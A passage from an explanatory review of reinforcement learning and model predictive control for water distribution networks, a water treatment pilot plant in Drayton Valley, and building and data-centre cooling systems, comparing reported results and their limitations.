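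WaterFutures calls the secret year a proxy for the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance when a policy moves from a simulator to the real system. The secret year tests whether a policy can handle new demands and events, but it uses the same pipes, sensor positions and simulator equations, which could also cause errors on a real network.

Monsia, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution*, used the competition's data to compare PPO with neural networks evolved by repeatedly varying and recombining the best ones. EPANET was too slow for this. *Gym4ReaL* also reports this problem and notes that EPANET's developers designed it for studying fixed scenarios, not for RL. Monsia and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate EPANET and evolved their controllers inside the imitation. They checked the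 imitation's accuracy over at most 50 steps, or about four hours, although the scenarios last three days. They ran the final comparison in EPANET.

| Controller | Violations of limits | Unevenness across the network | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 250 mg/L at each point | 0.840 | 8.915 | 1,080,000 | 3.61 |
| Best evolved controller | 0.463 | 5.180 | 484,300 | 3.63 |
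| PPO | 0.114 | 0.195 | 3,637 | 5.16 |

After 2.7 million training steps, PPO injected almost no chlorine. Monsia and colleagues call this a collapse and conclude that evolution outperformed RL, but their results suggest that the reward is a more likely cause than the algorithm. PPO beat the evolved controller on all four training goals, which were few violations, even concentrations, smooth injections and low chlorine use. Infection risk wasn't among the goals because contamination events are random and hard to score at each step. The water entering the network already contains chlorine, so adding almost none was a good solution to the problem PPO was given. An evolved controller trained on the same single combined score also stopped injecting. A utility that left infection risk out of its reward would get a policy that saves chlorine even during contamination events.

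More recently, *WaterAdmin* (2026) put AI agents in control of a simulated network, NET3, which has 97 nodes and comes with EPANET. Like the RL studies above, it reports no trial on a working water network.

### Optimising with the same simulator

An engineer with a good EPANET model can use an optimiser to search for the best pump settings directly, without training a policy, and MPC can repeat the search as new readings arrive. If the tariff changes or a pump breaks down, the engineer edits the model and the next plan accounts for the change. A trained policy may need retraining after such a change, and Hajgató and colleagues note that each of theirs works well only on the network it was trained on. They also say that MPC can run large networks in real time, citing Barcelona's.

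The usual argument for a trained policy is that it decides faster. Patel and colleagues write that genetic algorithms, which evolve schedules by trial and error in a simulator, often need hours to produce one. That would make them too slow to respond to a burst main. The advantage is smaller for routine decisions. Even if each simulator run took a full second, Nelder-Mead's 70 runs on D-Town would take little more than a minute.

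Training also takes simulator time. The D-Town policy took a million steps to train. Each training case started with a Nelder-Mead search and lasted at most 200 steps, so training required at least 5,000 searches as well.

- simulator runs for training: 1,000,000 + 5,000 × 70 = 1,350,000
- Nelder-Mead decisions from the same number of runs: 1,350,000 / 70 ≈ 19,300
- time covered at one decision an hour: about 2.2 years

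The case for RL is stronger when decisions are frequent or when each search takes a lot of computation, as it does when scheduling many pumps for a whole day.

RL is also said to handle uncertainty well, since a policy can practise on thousands of random demands and pipe breaks. This is a strength if the simulated events resemble real ones. But MPC can also allow for errors, as does the controller that Ürkmez and colleagues designed for Randers. Patel and colleagues argue that RL is more dependable than genetic algorithms because it converges to near-optimal solutions. However, the proof that Q-learning converges assumes that its values are stored in a table, and these studies use neural networks instead.

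A fair test would give RL and MPC the same network, forecasts and model errors. Hajgató, Patel, Monsia and their colleagues left MPC out of their comparisons. Software for such tests is improving. *EPANET Python Toolkit Control* documents EPyT-Control, a package that connects EPANET to standard RL libraries and includes classic controllers, so researchers can run both kinds of controller on the same simulated network.

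### Learning without a network model

MPC and simulator-trained RL both need somebody to build a hydraulic model and keep it up to date. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks*, a doctoral thesis at Aalborg University, Ledesma (2022) argues that small utilities can't afford the qualified staff for this. Ledesma proposes a pressure controller that adapts to the network using measurements from it, without a model of how the network behaves.

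Learning on the real system is feasible here because the controller has very little to learn. Let x be the distance of the pressure from its target and u the change in pumping. If the network responds in a roughly linear way and the cost grows with the square of the errors, the action value is a quadratic function. In the simplest case, written as a cost to minimise, it is

Q(x, u) = a x² + 2b x u + c u²

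The cost is lowest where its slope with respect to u is zero:

2b x + 2c u = 0, so u = −(b/c) x

The whole policy is one multiplication, and learning it means estimating three numbers. A real controller has more measurements and needs more numbers, but far fewer than the 130,000 or more weights in the neural network for D-Town. An engineer can also read the policy and see how strongly the pumps will react. But the linear approximation is most accurate near normal operation. Friction grows with flow to the power of 1.852, so a linear rule that works on an ordinary day may react wrongly during a fire.

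The controller still has to experiment by sometimes running the pumps differently from its rule. If it always followed the same rule u = −k x, the formula would become Q = (a − 2bk + ck²) x², and the controller could learn only the value of the whole bracket, not a, b and c separately. The same is true when it learns from logs recorded under a fixed rule. Ledesma proposes two methods to make the learning more robust when the data are poor.

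To keep these experiments safe, the controller explores only within preset limits, and a safety layer overrides any action predicted to break them. The method therefore still needs a model, but one accurate enough to keep the tank level and pressure within bounds is sufficient. An optimiser needs a more accurate model to find the cheapest schedule.

Ledesma tested the controller at Aalborg's Smart Water Infrastructures Laboratory, on a small-scale network of real pumps and pipes with an elevated tank. Pumps there can fail and sensors can drift as they do at a utility, but no customers depend on the water. The tests showed both strengths and limitations of the method. Carsten Kallesøe of the pump manufacturer Grundfos, who co-supervised the thesis, later worked on the model predictive controller for Randers.

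## The Drayton Valley treatment plant: logs and no simulator

Like the test network in Aalborg, the pilot plant in Drayton Valley, Alberta, Canada, is real equipment that no customers depend on. It stands in the same building as the town's drinking water plant and treats the same river water in the same way, but the treated water goes down the drain. Researchers at the University of Alberta use it to study RL for water treatment. They have plenty of logs but no simulator like EPANET.

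### The pilot and the river

*Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) describes the plant's two main treatment stages. A pump first adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump together. The water then passes through a membrane that holds back the clumps. The plant regularly cleans the membrane by pushing treated water through it in reverse, which is called backwashing. A full cycle of production, backwashing, draining and standby takes about 40 minutes.

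EPANET works because water in pipes follows well-known equations. The effect of a coagulant dose on river water is much harder to calculate because it depends on the particles and organic matter in the water, the water's temperature and the condition of the membrane. The river runs clear under the ice in winter, but melting snow brings mud and organic matter in spring. In 2021 the incoming water warmed from about 3 °C in April to 24 °C in July.

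Janjua, Shah and colleagues write in *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) that they had no accurate simulator of the plant and no resources to commission one. They add that riverbed erosion or a change in farming upstream can alter the water, and that installing sensors for every such cause would be impractical.

### A dosing controller that learned on the pilot

Operators choose the coagulant dose with jar tests. They add different doses to samples of river water, pick the one that leaves the water clearest, and tend to add extra in case the river gets dirtier. Liu wanted a controller that would adjust the dose continuously. Nobody drinks the pilot plant's water, and the plant has built-in protection against dangerous commands, so Liu could let the controller learn by trial and error on live equipment.

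Every three seconds, the first controller raised, lowered or kept the dose, with 5% of its choices made at random. Its reward was

r = −dose − 114.3 × (turbidity − 0.3)

Turbidity is the cloudiness of the treated water, and the second term applied only above the permitted limit of 0.3. In all five runs, the controller learned to stop dosing. That was the best policy under this reward because it was winter and the water stayed below the limit without any coagulant, so the reward was just minus the dose. The experiment showed that the software could learn on a real plant, but the task was very easy.

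The reward also left out organic matter, which uses up the chlorine that later disinfects the water. Liu's second reward included it, and deducted at least 5 points per step for exceeding the limit for turbidity or organic matter but only 1 for dosing at the maximum rate. With this reward, the controller, a Q-learning network, showed no improvement in 10 hours of live training.

One likely reason is delay. After a change in dose, the organic matter reading took 30 minutes to start responding and about three hours to settle. With a discount factor of 0.99, as in the first experiment, a reward 30 minutes ahead counts as follows:

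- one decision every 3 seconds: 0.99^600 ≈ 0.2% of its value
- one decision every 3 minutes: 0.99^10 ≈ 90% of its value

When Liu switched to three-minute decisions, the rewards improved, but only in one short run. Liu warns that luck or cleaner river water could explain the improvement.

Liu used a year of logs to choose the network's learning rate, but the controller started learning from scratch on the pilot.

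### Predicting sensor readings

Janjua and colleagues went back a step, from control to prediction. They trained a neural network to predict the discounted sum of a sensor's future readings, which has the same form as the sum of rewards in RL. With one reading a second and γ = 0.99, the sum mainly reflects the next 100 seconds. The network learns it with nearly the same update as Q-learning, with the next sensor reading o in place of the reward:

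prediction(s) ← prediction(s) + α [ o + γ prediction(s′) − prediction(s) ]

This update doesn't take a maximum over actions, so it avoids the overestimation that makes offline RL difficult.

Predictions don't affect the plant, so replaying the logs in order is equivalent to making the predictions live. In one test, the network trained on four days of data from November 2022 and predicted the fifth day well without further training. In a harder test, two copies of the network trained on data from November 1 to 23 and then predicted the first week of December. One copy kept learning during that week, while the other was frozen. Both were far off at first. The learning copy soon caught up with the real readings, but the frozen copy didn't.

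So a predictor can go out of date within about a week, at least for the two sensors in this test, water temperature and membrane pressure. That doesn't mean a controller should keep learning on a live plant, because a bad dose could do harm, unlike a bad prediction made while the predictor adjusts to new data.

### Why the learning rate is hard to choose

A network that keeps learning needs a suitable learning rate, the α in the update. If the rate is too low, the network adapts too slowly to changes in the river, and if it is too high, a few odd readings can undo what the network has learned. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that works best.

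That takes too long on a real plant. Coblin (2024), in *Calibration Models for Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compares the pilot's 86,000 or so readings a day with the million steps of a single training run on a common simulated task. At that rate, testing seven learning rates five times each would take more than a year:

- one run: 1,000,000 / 86,400 ≈ 11.6 days
- 35 runs: 35 × 11.6 ≈ 405 days

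The comparison wouldn't even be fair, because some runs would get clear winter water and others the spring melt.

*Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports tests of a faster way to choose a learner's settings. The researchers fit what they call a calibration model to the logs, train a learner in it with each candidate setting, and pick the setting that does best. Only the setting goes to the real plant, not the policy learned in the model, so the model has to rank the settings correctly but doesn't have to be accurate enough to train a good policy.

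Wang and others had proposed the idea in 2022 and tested it on simple simulated tasks. Liu used a model of this kind to choose the learning rate, but didn't test on the pilot whether other rates worked better.

### How the nearest-neighbour model works

A common way to model a plant is to train a neural network to predict the next readings from the current ones. Simulating an hour requires feeding the network its own predictions thousands of times in a row. Each prediction is slightly wrong, and the error carries into the next one. If the error grew by 5% at each step, it would be about 130 times as large after 100 steps. The network soon reaches combinations of readings that the plant has never produced, where its predictions are guesses.

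The nearest-neighbour model avoids this by reusing recorded readings instead of calculating new ones:

1. It starts from a moment in the logs.
2. It finds the three recorded moments with the most similar readings.
3. It picks one of the three at random, favouring the closest.
4. It moves to the readings that came next in the logs after that moment, and passes them to the learner.
5. It repeats the process from there.

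In Coblin's version, the chance of picking a moment at distance d is proportional to 1 − d / (sum of the three distances). For distances of 1, 2 and 7, the chances are 45%, 40% and 15%.

Every set of readings in the simulation is one the plant produced, so errors can't build up into impossible values, however long it runs. The steps between readings can still be unrealistic, because two similar moments may come from different weeks, and moving from one to the other could change the river temperature within a second. The model also can't produce conditions missing from the logs.

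Coblin saw both kinds of error in a simulated maze. The nearest-neighbour models made jumps longer than the rules allowed, and the neural network moved into walls. The neural network still ranked the settings better there, so a model that avoids impossible states isn't necessarily better for choosing settings.

The results also depend on how the model measures similarity. The simpler version compares the readings directly. The other, called Laplacian, first trains a network to place moments close together if they tend to follow each other in time. In a maze, this puts two points on opposite sides of a wall far apart, because getting from one to the other takes many steps.

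Coblin and colleagues guard against flukes by building five copies of the model, each from the logs with a different fifth left out. They then give each setting the worst rank it gets from any copy. In Coblin's example, three copies rank three settings 1-2-3, 2-1-3 and 1-2-3, so the final ranks are 2, 2 and 3. The first two settings tie, although two of the three copies ranked the first one higher.

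### What the models got right

The pilot's logs cover more than two years, with 480 channels recorded once a second. The researchers removed channels that were constant or had long gaps and added information about the plant's operating mode, which left them with 142 features. Their first experiment used about 350,000 steps from a single week. They ran each model for 30,000 steps, or more than eight hours, and compared the results with real readings of membrane pressure, water temperature and turbidity.

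The neural models tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, or less than two minutes. The nearest-neighbour models produced realistic pressure readings over the whole run but did less well on temperature and turbidity.

The researchers then trained a predictor like Janjua and colleagues' at a range of learning rates, both inside each model and on replayed logs. The nearest-neighbour models generally ranked the learning rates in the same order as the replay. The simpler version came closest to the replay's ranking for temperature and turbidity, even though the Laplacian version produced more realistic readings. Coblin also found that one of the neural models predicted an almost constant pressure but still ranked the learning rates for pressure roughly correctly. Realism therefore appears neither necessary nor sufficient for a good ranking.

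The thesis also suggests that this was an easy test. Learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.01 all did about equally well on replayed temperature readings, as did rates from 0.0001 to 0.01 for pressure. The training algorithm's usual default, 0.001, is in both ranges, so an engineer who used it for those two sensors would have done about as well without a calibration model.

### A year of logs and the changing seasons

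More logs should help a model cover more conditions. Coblin and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour model from a full year of data, keeping every tenth reading, for a total of 3.2 million readings. Building it took about 10 hours on an ordinary processor. They compared it with the one-week model on data from April, May and July 2023, after the training year had ended.

The researchers used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one series in time to line it up with another, to measure how closely the simulated readings matched the real ones. On all four versions of the measure they tried, the year-long model was better for temperature and the one-week model was better for turbidity. For pressure, the one-week model was better on three of the four. The year-long model produced a wider range of patterns, but it wasn't clearly more accurate.

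The researchers tested both models using information that a utility couldn't have in advance. They started each simulation from the recorded moment most similar to a real moment in the test month.

The last experiment was closer to how a plant would use the method. It trained a predictor on the first six months of the year and used the other six months to build the calibration model, which was then used to choose a learning rate for the predictor's continued training. On the real data, low rates worked well in April, but the lowest did worse in later months because the predictor had more to adapt to. In the calibration model, rates of about 0.00001 to 0.0001 did best, and the differences between months didn't appear. Starting from moments that resembled the target month made little difference.

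Splitting the data in half was important. When Coblin used the whole year for both jobs, a very low learning rate of 0.000001 always performed best in the calibration model, because the predictor had already learned everything in that model and did not need to adapt.

In all the 2026 experiments, the learner only predicted sensor readings and never controlled the plant. A controller would be harder to test, because a replayed log doesn't record how the water would have responded to a different dose. The calibration model would have to estimate that from past dose changes, which Janjua and colleagues write typically happen no more than once a day. At that rate, two years of logs would have about 63 million rows but at most 730 dose changes, many of them made in response to changes in the river.

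### RLCore and RLTune

Martha White, a co-author of both the 2023 and 2026 studies, is co-founder and chief technology officer of RLCore, which sells RL software to water and wastewater plants. The company launched RLTune in June 2026. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, White and chief executive Ganesh Rao say that the software first learns from a year or two of a plant's logs, then keeps adapting while it runs. It can adjust chemical doses, pumps and the blowers that aerate wastewater, and operators can take over at any time. According to RLCore's product page, *RL Tune*, the software needs no simulator and changes setpoints only within limits the customer sets.

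Rao gives a football game as an example of when an operator might need to step in, because the operator knows demand will rise and the software lacks that information. The logs lack it too, since they record how operators prepared for past games but not why.

The company claims in a press release, published by Water Online as *RLCore Unveils RLTune*, that its software reduces chemical and energy use by 15–25%. In the interview, Rao was more cautious about one new customer, which spends about $250,000 a month on power. Rao said "our simulation" showed savings of 15% or 20%, with real data to follow within two months. Rao would be happy with 5%, or about $12,500 a month.

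Some of the claims do concern real plants. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* says the results of a pilot project in the town indicate that cuts of 13% in chemicals and 15% in backwash water are "possible". It doesn't say how long the project ran or what the software was compared with. On its website, RLCore presents the 13% cut as already achieved. It also claims a 47% cut in the chemicals for a scrubber, which cleans waste gases, at the utility EPCOR. In a testimonial on the same site, EPCOR confirms that it is saving on chemicals. Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports yearly efficiency gains of 10–20% and says the technology is in use at three sites, but Amii is the research institute where several of the Drayton Valley researchers work.

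No independent measurements of these savings seem to be public. Even a real 13% cut in coagulant would be hard to interpret, because operators deliberately add more than their jar tests show is needed. Software or a simple rule could save that much just by reducing this safety margin, but the dose might then be too low when the river suddenly turned muddy.

In a before-and-after comparison, cleaner river water could also look like better control. Liu proposed getting a proper baseline at Drayton Valley by copying the operators' decisions from the main plant to the pilot. Researchers could then alternate between those decisions and the learned controller on the same equipment, through winter and the spring melt.

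## Cooling plants in buildings and data centres

Operators of plants that cool offices, shops and data centres have already let a learned controller and the existing one take turns on the same equipment to compare them. Liu proposed this kind of comparison for Drayton Valley.

A large cooling plant has two loops of water. One carries chilled water around the building, where it absorbs heat from the air. A chiller moves that heat into the other loop, the condenser water, which releases it outdoors through cooling towers. Running the tower fans harder uses more electricity, but it makes the condenser water colder, so the chillers need less. The best balance depends on the weather and the load (the amount of heat the plant has to remove). Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain that most plants follow fixed rules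 based on experience and basic physics. There are too many combinations of settings for engineers to find the best one for every condition.

Early RL studies tried to improve on such rules in simulation. Wei, Wang and Zhu (2017) tested a controller in EnergyPlus, which simulates buildings' energy use. The controller cut energy costs compared with a rule-based one and kept rooms within the desired temperature range. Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, reported a 22% improvement over EnergyPlus's own controller in a simulated data centre.

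Most studies still test their controllers only in simulation. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control from their abstracts. Eighteen used only simulation, and five used physical hardware or a working facility. Luo and colleagues cite a few earlier RL tests in real buildings, which covered a single room, one floor of an office and the hot-water systems of 20 houses.

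### Google's data centres

Google's first system only advised its operators. According to 3DTested's *Google Slashes Data Center Cooling Costs By 40 Percent*, it used neural networks trained on readings from the data centre's existing sensors. Some networks predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the building's total energy use to that of its computers. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system then recommended settings.

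The article reports a 40% cut in cooling energy and a 15% cut in PUE. The second figure can't be literally true. Google's average PUE was 1.12 in 2016, according to Electronics Cooling (2018), and a 15% cut would bring it to 0.95, which would mean that the building used less energy than the computers inside it. The 15% probably refers to the overhead, the 12 kWh that the building uses on top of every 100 kWh for computing. PUE would then fall from 1.12 to about 1.10. The company's average was still about 1.12 in 2018, so the system had not visibly changed it by then.

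Operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a later version that controls the cooling directly. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use, and sends the best permitted combination to the plant. Google surrounded it with eight safety measures:

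- The software rejects actions when it has low confidence in its predictions.
- It checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again.
- Software monitors the plant continuously for broken limits.
- If the AI breaks a limit, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state.
- Transfers of control are gradual, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud software and the plant stay in constant communication.
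- The old rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the AI at any time.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allows, giving up some savings for reliability.

Gamble and Gao report that the improvement over the historical baseline, measured in electricity per ton of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW of heat removed), grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. This measure adjusts for the amount of cooling but not for the weather, and nine months don't cover every season. One operator praised the system for using winter conditions to make colder water, so some of the growth may have come from the season rather than from learning.

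Sources differ on whether to call this RL. Gamble and Gao never use the term, and Ullah and colleagues classify neural-network prediction of PUE separately from RL. But Luo and colleagues, who also worked at DeepMind and Google, describe their own RL algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

The system may not count as reinforcement learning, because it predicts the results of each option and picks the best, which needs only ordinary prediction and a search. A case for the term can still be made, since today's setting affects tomorrow's choices and the system learns from data it helped to produce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes two checks that an RL platform called Horizon runs on a proposed problem. If nothing in the current state helps to predict the next one, ordinary prediction is enough. If no part of the state both responds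 to the action and predicts the reward, it is enough to estimate the return of each action separately. A cooling plant should pass both checks, because a setpoint changes the water temperature, which affects later energy use. The problem is therefore sequential, but a controller that looks only a short way ahead uses little of that structure.

### Three hours of exploration and a week of logs

Another team at Google tried MPC with a model learned from deliberate experiments. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes their controller, which set the fan speed and water valve of every air-cooling unit on a server floor. These units use chilled water to cool the air and blow it towards the servers.

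The model was linear. It predicted the next temperatures and pressures from the last five readings and settings, 30 seconds apart, plus the latest server load and water temperature. To collect data for it, the researchers let each setting wander at random:

next setting = current setting + random step, kept between a minimum and a maximum

The researchers took the minimum and maximum control settings from past operation and limited the size of each change to protect the equipment. After three hours the controller had a usable model and began planning with it, updating the plan every 30 seconds.

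Lazic and colleagues compared this model, trained on random exploration, with two others, using each to control cooling for about a day. One was trained on a week of logs from the old controllers, 56 times as much data. The other was trained on three hours in which the controller always took the action it currently predicted would be best, without deliberate exploration. At similar server loads and water temperatures, cooling cost 3–12% more with the model trained on logs than with the one trained on random exploration, and 18–31% more with the one trained without deliberate exploration.

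The week of logs was less useful because the old controllers kept the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from the temperature of the incoming water. A model trained on those logs can predict the air temperature from the water temperature alone, without learning how the fans and valves affect it.

The old controllers were PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which respond to the current error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error changes. With the same temperature targets, the new controller cost 6% less to run than the old ones. When it controlled the temperature in front of the servers directly, it cost 9% less. The old controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. The main comparison used one day of data from the new controller and a week from the old ones, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure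 would need longer tests.

In the reviews published by NIPS (2018), one referee asked Lazic and colleagues to compare their system with DeepMind's. They include no comparison in the paper and describe the two systems as complementary, because DeepMind's adjusts the water plant and theirs adjusts the server floor. They describe their method as model-based RL, so the term can also cover MPC if the controller learns its model by acting.

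### How BCOOLER chooses its settings

Luo and colleagues applied the approach used in Google's data centres to two commercial sites, working with Trane, which supplies building management systems. Their controller, BCOOLER, had no simulator to train in. Every five minutes it received 50 sensor readings, selected from 176, and chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow, pressure, and the number of chillers, towers and pumps to run. The reward was minus the energy the plant used in those five minutes.

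The controller must stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. An action limit might cap a chiller's temperature setpoint, and the software can guarantee compliance by never proposing a setpoint above the cap. A limit on a reading might require the water reaching the building to stay at or below 45 °F, which no software can guarantee because the water's temperature also depends on the weather and the people in the building.

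BCOOLER works in four steps:

1. Each day it trains ten neural networks on data from the plant. For any set of readings and settings, they predict the average power over the next 15 minutes and the highest or lowest value of each limited reading.
2. Every five minutes it generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy the action limits.
3. It discards combinations that it predicts will break a limit on a reading.
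4. It usually picks the combination with the best predicted energy use, but 5% of the time it explores.

The steps use the average μ of the ten predictions and their standard deviation σ, which measures how much the networks disagree:

- keep a combination only if μ + σ for each reading is within its upper limit
- normal choice: the lowest μ + σ for power
- exploration: a random choice that favours low μ − σ for power

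Suppose only three combinations are left, and the water may not exceed 45 °F. The numbers are invented.

| Combination | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted highest temperature (°F) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 ± 5 | 44.5 ± 0.3 |
| B | 385 ± 25 | 44.0 ± 0.5 |
| C | 370 ± 10 | 44.8 ± 0.4 |

C uses the least power but is ruled out because 44.8 + 0.4 is more than 45. In normal operation BCOOLER picks A, since 405 is less than B's 410. When it explores, it favours B, which could use as little as 360 kW. The controller therefore avoids uncertain settings most of the time and occasionally tries them to collect data. It makes 288 decisions a day and explores in about 14 of them, always within the predicted limits.

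The search has to be fast because the controller needs an answer within a minute. Seven of the settings are continuous and five are whole numbers. With only four values for each continuous setting, the possible combinations at one site are

4⁷ × (4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 4) ≈ 7 million

BCOOLER removes each setting's forbidden values before combining the remaining values with those of the next setting, which cuts the number of combinations to about 100,000. It also tries more values close to the current setting than far from it.

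Like HOFLON, the controller for plant start-ups, BCOOLER avoids the build-up of overestimates by learning from the observed outcomes of each action. But it uses outcomes from only the next fifteen minutes, or three decisions, so it can't learn to cool a building in the morning to save energy in the afternoon.

Because the controller looked only a short time ahead, engineers also had to write part of the policy by hand. A chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so whether to stop one depends on whether the others can meet the cooling demand for that long. A fixed rule therefore set the number of chillers, and the learned part of the policy controlled the remaining settings. The researchers left out the order in which chillers start, because the plant has to balance their running time over several weeks.

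### Three months at two sites

One site was a university plant that cools several buildings. The other was a commercial complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months, each plant alternated daily between BCOOLER and Trane's existing rules. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran once on each day of the week every two weeks.

Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover, when the plant was still reacting to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by its number of hours. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

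This is much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, because both controllers ran with nearly the same weather, equipment and customers. The baseline was also better than usual, since engineers had tuned the old rules while preparing the plants for the test. But the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and the load was high, probably because equipment near full capacity leaves the controller few choices. The savings over a whole year could be smaller, especially in a hot climate.

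Savings at one site also grew during the test. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes or cooler autumn weather could explain this, but the design of the test can't separate their effects.

Some of the improvement came from changing the balance between the cooling towers and the chillers. The old rules kept the target temperature of the condenser water constant. BCOOLER usually chose a lower target, which used more electricity in the towers but less in the plant as a whole.

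BCOOLER kept the readings within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did. Some of the limits turned out to be too strict, because the building managers had never had to specify them so precisely. At times no combination of settings satisfied all of them, and in other cases the limits stopped BCOOLER from taking useful actions that the old rules took. The team and the managers relaxed both kinds of limit along the way, so the record partly reflects those changes.

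The old rules also remained as a fallback, taking over automatically if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than the tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Staff on either side could also switch BCOOLER off. A Trane operator then had to turn it back on by hand.

### When a model ignores the controls

The team started with less than a year of logs recorded under the old rules. Those rules were deterministic, and many settings had the same value throughout, so models trained on the logs predicted energy use well but made almost no use of the settings.

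Suppose the condenser-water target is 75 °F throughout the logs, and power varies with the load and the weather. A network can then predict power accurately from the load and weather alone. It may predict the same power for a target of 70 °F as for 75 °F, which gives the controller no basis for choosing between them. In the one-tank example, an untried action looked too good, whereas here it appears to have no effect. An ensemble may not reveal the fault, because ten networks that all ignore the target will agree with each other.

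Average prediction error didn't reveal it either, so the researchers wrote tests for their models, as programmers do for software. Each test changes one setting, holds everything else constant, and compares the change in the prediction with what engineers expect. At a load of 200 tons, for example, two chillers use more energy than one, while at 800 tons they use less. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and combined the results into one score:

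score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

A lower score is better, and the score became the main criterion for deciding whether a new model could go into use. But the tests can check only what engineers already know, and some of the expected values came from the old logs, after the researchers had filtered out other influences.

To improve the score, the researchers used only the relevant readings and settings for each group of predictions. This sometimes made the average error worse, but they accepted that to get a model that responded to the controls. Even then, the model didn't learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affects energy use, although those pumps use a lot of electricity.

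The team then trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation and threw out the old logs, which were about ten times as large. They say settings and conditions moved together so closely under the old rules that the model couldn't tell their effects apart. They didn't measure how much this or any other fix contributed. A fair comparison would have required running two versions side by side long enough to cover different weather, and the tests were too short for that.

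New data also had problems because sensors drift. In one case, the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the pipe to the building. The limit of 45 °F applied to the pipe, so a chiller set to 45 °F produced water that measured 43 °F there. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading up to 45 °F and saved energy.

This adjustment helps only if the sensor on the pipe is the accurate one. If that sensor reads 2 °F too low, the water is actually at 47 °F, and the controller has learned to exploit a faulty reading. Recalibrating the chiller's sensor also causes trouble, because a setting of 47 °F then produces water that measures 47 °F on the pipe, and the controller has to unlearn the old difference from new data. Cleaning a chiller has a similar effect because it abruptly raises the chiller's efficiency.

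### A data centre controlled from logs alone

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, got a useful policy from the old controller's logs alone, which the BCOOLER team couldn't do. They used two server rooms in a commercial data centre in China that host a large video-sharing site. Every five minutes, the policy set the fan speeds and water valves of up to 11 air-cooling units per room. The logs covered 20 months in Room A and 15 months in Room B, with about 320,000 samples across both rooms.

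The reward subtracts four penalties from a constant. They cover fan speed, valve opening, air temperature in front of the servers, and the temperature of the air leaving each unit. Each temperature penalty has the form

ln(1 + e^(temperature − limit))

The penalty is about 0.05 at 3 °C below the limit, 0.7 at the limit and 3 at 3 °C above it, so it discourages the policy from approaching the limit as well as from exceeding it.

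The fan penalty uses the cube of the speed because a fan's power grows with the cube of its speed. If one fan runs at full speed and another at 60%, together they use 1³ + 0.6³ = 1.22 times the power of one fan at full speed. Two fans at 80% move roughly the same total amount of air but use 0.8³ + 0.8³ = 1.02 times that power, about 16% less than the first pair. A single policy for all the fans can coordinate them this way, which separate PID controllers don't do.

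To get more out of narrow logs, the researchers built some knowledge of the room into a learned model. Its neural network links each temperature sensor to its neighbours and to the nearest cooling units, so it doesn't have to discover the layout from data. The model also has to predict each step in both directions:

forward change from now to next + backward change from next to now = 0

Zhan and colleagues call this time-reversal symmetry. Heat doesn't flow backwards, but the rule asks only that the two predictions agree about the same step. The policy then maximises

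λ × Q − (policy's action − logged action)² − violation of the symmetry rule

The first two terms are the same as in the offline method TD3+BC. The last term discourages actions for which the model's predictions are inconsistent with each other. Before deploying any of the trained policies, the researchers chose among them by using off-policy evaluation and inspecting their decisions.

Between January and December 2024, the policies ran for more than 2,000 hours. The data centre's operator let them control only four units per room at first, then six, then all. The table gives the energy used by the air-cooling units for every 100 kWh used by the servers.

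| Controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A (kWh) | Room B (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | May 5–6 | 4.32–4.42 | 6.03–6.04 |
| RL, 4 units | May 7–9 | 3.62–3.68 | 5.16–5.19 |
| RL, 6 units | September 23–29 | 3.63 | 5.06 |
| RL, all units | November 11–12 (A), October 30 – November 1 (B) | 3.40 | 4.85 |

The reported saving of 14–21% comes from these figures. The top of the range comes from comparing 24 hours under the policy in November with a few hours under PID control six months earlier. Server load was similar, but other conditions may have changed in between. A longer test in Room B is more convincing. The policy controlled four units for two weeks, then the PID controllers ran them for the next two weeks. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

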